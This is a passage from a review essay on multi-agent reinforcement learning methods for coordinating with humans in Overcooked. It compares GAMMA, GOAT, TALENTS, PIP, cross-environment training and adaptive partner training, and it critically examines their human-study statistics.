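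The GOAT figures are even stranger. Forty people played six rounds each, for a total of 240 games, or 20 for each agent in each kitchen, yet the p-value for GOAT's lead over CoMeDi on Multi-strategy Counter is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰. Even with 40 games for each agent, an ordinary t-test gives a p-value that small only if the difference is more than a thousand times its standard error. That ratio isn't believable for one-minute games scored in steps of 20 points.

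Perhaps people played more games than the papers describe, or the researchers took several measurements from each game. Either way, they probably treated results from the same person as independent. A skilled player tends to do well every time, so this would make the standard errors too small.

The larger effects in the GAMMA study could hold even if the true standard errors were much larger than reported. If they were three times as large, FCP + GAMMA would still be far ahead of FCP in both kitchens, and MEP + GAMMA would still lead MEP on Multi-strategy Counter by about two and a half standard errors. But GAMMA HA's lead over MEP on Counter Circuit would no longer be significant, which would also weaken the case against the ceiling explanation for GOAT. The same check for GOAT would require its scores for each player.

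## How the approach compares with other methods

Jaques's group ran both of its human studies itself and compared GAMMA and GOAT mostly with older methods. Other researchers have since tested the two against newer methods, which performed better. One of the newer methods relies on the same kind of partner model as GAMMA, so the results aren't simply evidence against the approach.

### Guessing what kind of partner it is

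GAMMA's Cooperator has to infer what its partner is like from its memory of the game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and three other universities, introduced TALENTS, which explicitly estimates the partner's style of play. TALENTS trains a partner model much like GAMMA's and sorts its latent space into clusters, each representing one style. For every practice game, it draws a partner from one cluster and identifies that cluster to the Cooperator, which can then learn a different response to each style.

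With a new partner, the Cooperator has to find the cluster itself. At each step, the decoder predicts the partner's next action once for every cluster. When the partner acts, clusters that made the action look unlikely lose weight, and the Cooperator plays the response for the cluster with the most weight. The method then redistributes some of the weight equally among all K clusters:

new weight = (1 − α) · updated weight + α / K

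TALENTS redistributes weight among the clusters so that none is ruled out, which lets it change its guess quickly if the partner changes. The researchers set α to 0.4, so old evidence loses about 40% of its influence at every step and the guess depends mostly on the partner's last few actions. In one test, they swapped the simulated partner for another halfway through the game. A version of TALENTS without the redistribution kept its old guess and scored less in the second half.

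The researchers recruited 119 people, who each played one four-minute game with TALENTS, one with GAMMA and one with a plain agent trained directly with the simulated population. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both. Players also rated it above the plain agent for trust and for how fluently the team worked. The researchers don't compare GAMMA with the plain agent in the written results, so it's unclear whether GAMMA's generated partners improved play with people in this study. The researchers excluded inactive players, and the degrees of freedom in their tests imply that about 86 people remained in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of ratings.

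The researchers compared GAMMA with the plain agent in simulation, using three populations in four kitchens. GAMMA won 8 of the 12 comparisons but lost all three on Forced Coordination, where a counter separates the cooks and each depends on the other. Two of those three losses could be due to chance, but the third was clear, at 48 points to 79. The researchers suspect that the partner model produces many ineffective partners, and that the Cooperator earns too little reward with them in this kitchen to learn much. GAMMA's other loss was larger, at 388 to 640 in a ring-shaped kitchen.

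If the researchers are right about Forced Coordination, GOAT might do better there, because its adversary has little reason to choose ineffective partners.

Another simulated test included E3T, a much simpler method. E3T uses self-play, but makes the practice partner act partly at random and trains the agent to predict what its partner will do. It needs no population or recordings.

| Method | Average score | Standard error |
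|---|---|---|
| TALENTS | 606 | 28 |
| E3T | 549 | 25 |
| GAMMA | 374 | 25 |
| Plain agent | 344 | 24 |

E3T's lead over GAMMA is far too large to be chance, while GAMMA's lead over the plain agent could easily be.

These tests may understate what GAMMA can do. The researchers were running a competing method in a modified game, with two recipes, three cooking stations and time limits on orders. They trained each partner model on 500 to 700 games, while Liang and colleagues used 100,000. Their games were longer, but GAMMA still had much less play to learn from. The TALENTS Cooperator chooses its actions based on the current state of the kitchen and the guessed cluster, with no other memory of the game. If the researchers gave GAMMA the same network without the cluster, it had no way to adapt to its partner.

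TALENTS's lead likely comes from identifying the partner. The shortage of recorded games can't explain it, because TALENTS learned from the same games. When the researchers put all the partners in a single cluster, which gives the Cooperator no information about them, TALENTS scored 651, compared with 866 with 11 clusters. But it scored only 620 with four clusters, lower than with one, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

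### GOAT in an outside study

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) introduces PIP, a method for games in which an agent can't observe everything. In its human study, each of the 66 participants played with PIP, GAMMA and GOAT, then ranked them.

| Agent | Average score | Standard error | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMMA | 356 | 20 | 10 people |
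| GOAT | 370 | 18 | 8 people |
| PIP | 476 | 23 | 48 people |

PIP did much better than either, and nearly three quarters of the players preferred it. As with TALENTS, the winning method's developers ran the comparison.

The small difference between GAMMA and GOAT is more informative, because the researchers had no obvious stake in it. GOAT scored only 4% higher, a difference well within what chance could produce, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues had found a 38% lead on Multi-strategy Counter. This suggests that GOAT's advantage depends heavily on the setting, as the group's own results on Counter Circuit already indicated. It doesn't refute the earlier result, because the two studies used different versions of the game.

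### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Jaques's group has also tried training agents without varied partners. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha, Carvalho, Liang, Du, Jaques and colleagues trained an agent entirely in self-play, but in a different kitchen each time. They call the method Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC).

The researchers argue that an agent trained in a single kitchen can succeed by memorising a routine, such as walking to the third square and pressing "interact". If the kitchen keeps changing, no fixed routine works, so the agent has to learn what the task requires and how to respond to another player. Those skills should also help it work with a stranger.

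The Dual Destination game illustrates the difference between self-play, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) and Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC). Two players start on opposite sides of a small grid, with one green square above them and one below, and earn points while they stand on different green squares. Self-play agents settle on a convention such as "red goes up, blue goes down" and fail with a partner who learned the opposite. An FCP agent can learn to go wherever its partner doesn't, but it fails if the squares move. CEC agents train with random positions for the players and the squares. They scored 0.931 out of a possible 0.955 with new partners on the original grid, which was not in their training.

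CEC's score fell sharply, to 0.40, when the researchers added a pair of pink squares so that the players could succeed on either colour. That was still higher than the scores for a population-trained agent (0.25) and plain self-play (0.08). Changing the environment evidently doesn't solve the problem of choosing among several good conventions.

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens by rearranging the pots, ingredients, plates and serving counters. They trained each agent for 3 billion timesteps and kept the five original kitchens out of CEC's training. In 100 other new kitchens, FCP and E3T agents, each trained in a single kitchen, scored zero. GAMMA and GOAT also train for one kitchen at a time, so they would probably have the same problem, which is a serious limitation for a household robot.

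Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring, another of the original kitchens. Participants played with CEC, a version of CEC with extra training in the test kitchen, and agents trained with plain self-play, FCP and E3T. The study did not include GAMMA. CEC scored significantly higher than FCP, even though FCP, unlike CEC, had trained in the test kitchens. E3T scored highest, but people rated both versions of CEC as better partners. Participants found CEC the most adaptable and the least frustrating, and it bumped into them least often. The researchers suggest that CEC may score lower with people who play badly because it adapts to them.

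These results weaken the case that an agent must practise with diverse partners, because CEC practised only with itself. But FCP is fairly easy to beat, since it was by far the weakest method on Counter Circuit in Liang and colleagues' study. It is still unknown how CEC would compare with GAMMA in a kitchen where GAMMA had trained.

Varying both the kitchens and the partners may work best, though the first attempt to combine them did poorly. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's partly random partner to CEC, the average cross-play score in the original kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They think the harder training problem needs a larger network and more training time. Zhang and colleagues later developed CECP, which combines varied kitchens with a population of partners. It outscored the existing methods they tested in the five original kitchens, both in cross-play and with human proxies. They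 also found that separately trained CEC agents can act differently in the same situation on Counter Circuit, which is a reason to train with more than one partner even when the kitchens vary.

### Does Overcooked test coordination?

Random partners and unfamiliar kitchens both put the agent in situations it wouldn't otherwise encounter. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that this exposure is most of what an agent needs in the original Overcooked. They think agents often fail with strangers because the stranger leads them into a state they have never seen, rather than because their plans are incompatible.

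A guessing game shows how low scores with new partners can look like a failure to coordinate even when the players don't need to agree on anything. One player sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, and the other has to name the animal. Every button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so the second player can always work out the answer. Self-play agents still fail with new partners because they have only learned what a few particular bulbs mean.

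To test this in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and another ten that started their practice games from situations reached when different agents played together. The second group still practised only with their own copies, so they had no chance to develop conventions with each other. The table shows the three kitchens where agents trained in ordinary self-play had trouble with unfamiliar partners.

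| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with copy / with stranger | Added starting situations: with copy / with stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

Scores with strangers more than doubled in two of the kitchens, without any new partners. This fits an explanation Carroll and colleagues could not rule out, which is that a human clone helps mainly because it behaves erratically. Some of GAMMA's generated partners could help mainly for the same reason.

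But Gessler and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the original game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. On Counter Circuit, 44 points of the original 104-point gap between scores with copies and scores with strangers remained, and on Coordination Ring, 71 of 118 remained. The strangers were also AI agents trained the same way, not people. Gessler and colleagues didn't test Multi-strategy Counter, where the cooks have to agree on a soup and knowing more situations may not be enough. Their criticism therefore applies more to the Counter Circuit results than to GOAT's lead in that harder kitchen.

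*Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) compares a new method with GAMMA in simulation. One cook can sometimes do most of the work alone, so the paper uses kitchens where a high score requires the players to work together.

Gessler and colleagues propose a new version of the game in which players see only part of the kitchen. In some layouts, only one player can see which dish to make. Players may have to agree on signals during play, using feedback about whether a delivery was correct. In one such layout, self-play agents scored 145 with copies of themselves and −81 with partners they hadn't trained with. Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries can lose points. Adding starting situations to the agents' training raised the score with unfamiliar partners only to −55.

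FCP was the only method with a positive average score with strangers in all six new layouts, but its highest average was 46. Training with varied partners seems to help a little, though FCP did worse than the other methods in the two layouts where players show each other the recipe by starting to cook it. GAMMA was not tested. Its Cooperator learns to infer a partner's habits during a game, so these layouts would be a good test of whether it can also learn a partner's signals.

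### Partners who adapt too

People also change how they play in response to the agent. In *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (2026), Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues object that most training methods use partners with fixed strategies. An agent can do well with such partners by following one safe routine, without learning to adapt or to anticipate how a partner will adapt to it.

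Their method starts with simple agents that follow fixed strategies and trains partners to adapt to them. It then freezes these partners and trains the final agent with them. Two agents that learn together often develop private signals, but these partners can't do so with the final agent because they have stopped learning.

The researchers tested the approach in a version of Overcooked with three recipes, each of which needs an ingredient from both players. The adaptive partners learned to wait and see which recipe the other player chose, and the final agent learned to take advantage of this by choosing first. In simulation, it succeeded in 90% of games with new adaptive partners, compared with 57.5% for the best competing method.

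*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), a longer version of the paper, has revised results and a better comparison. The same network succeeded in 63% of games after training with fixed partners and in 82% after training with adaptive ones. Five other kinds of agent also improved, so the benefit doesn't depend on one network design. However, the test partners came from the same training procedure as the practice partners, which favours the method.

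The human study avoids that problem. Twenty-five people played two rounds of five games with the new agent and two rounds with PACE, an earlier method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner. They completed 80% of the dishes with the new agent and 52% with PACE. The new agent also improved over the five games in a round, while PACE did not. The study is small and doesn't include GAMMA or GOAT, but it suggests that practising with adaptive partners also helps an agent cooperate with people.

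GAMMA's partners can adapt to some extent during a game, because the decoder takes account of the game so far. If the recorded players started passing onions after their teammate did, the decoder could learn to do the same. But z stays fixed for the whole game, and the decoder can only learn forms of adaptation that appear in the recordings. Recordings of simulated players whose training has finished may contain little adaptation. Because each game uses a new z, the Cooperator also never practises with a partner who remembers the previous game, as a person would.

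It seems possible to fix this without giving up the partner model. Researchers could record a series of games between adaptive players and train the model on the whole series. Biswas and colleagues plan a similar combination. They already have adaptive partners and want to make them more varied by basing them on models of people.
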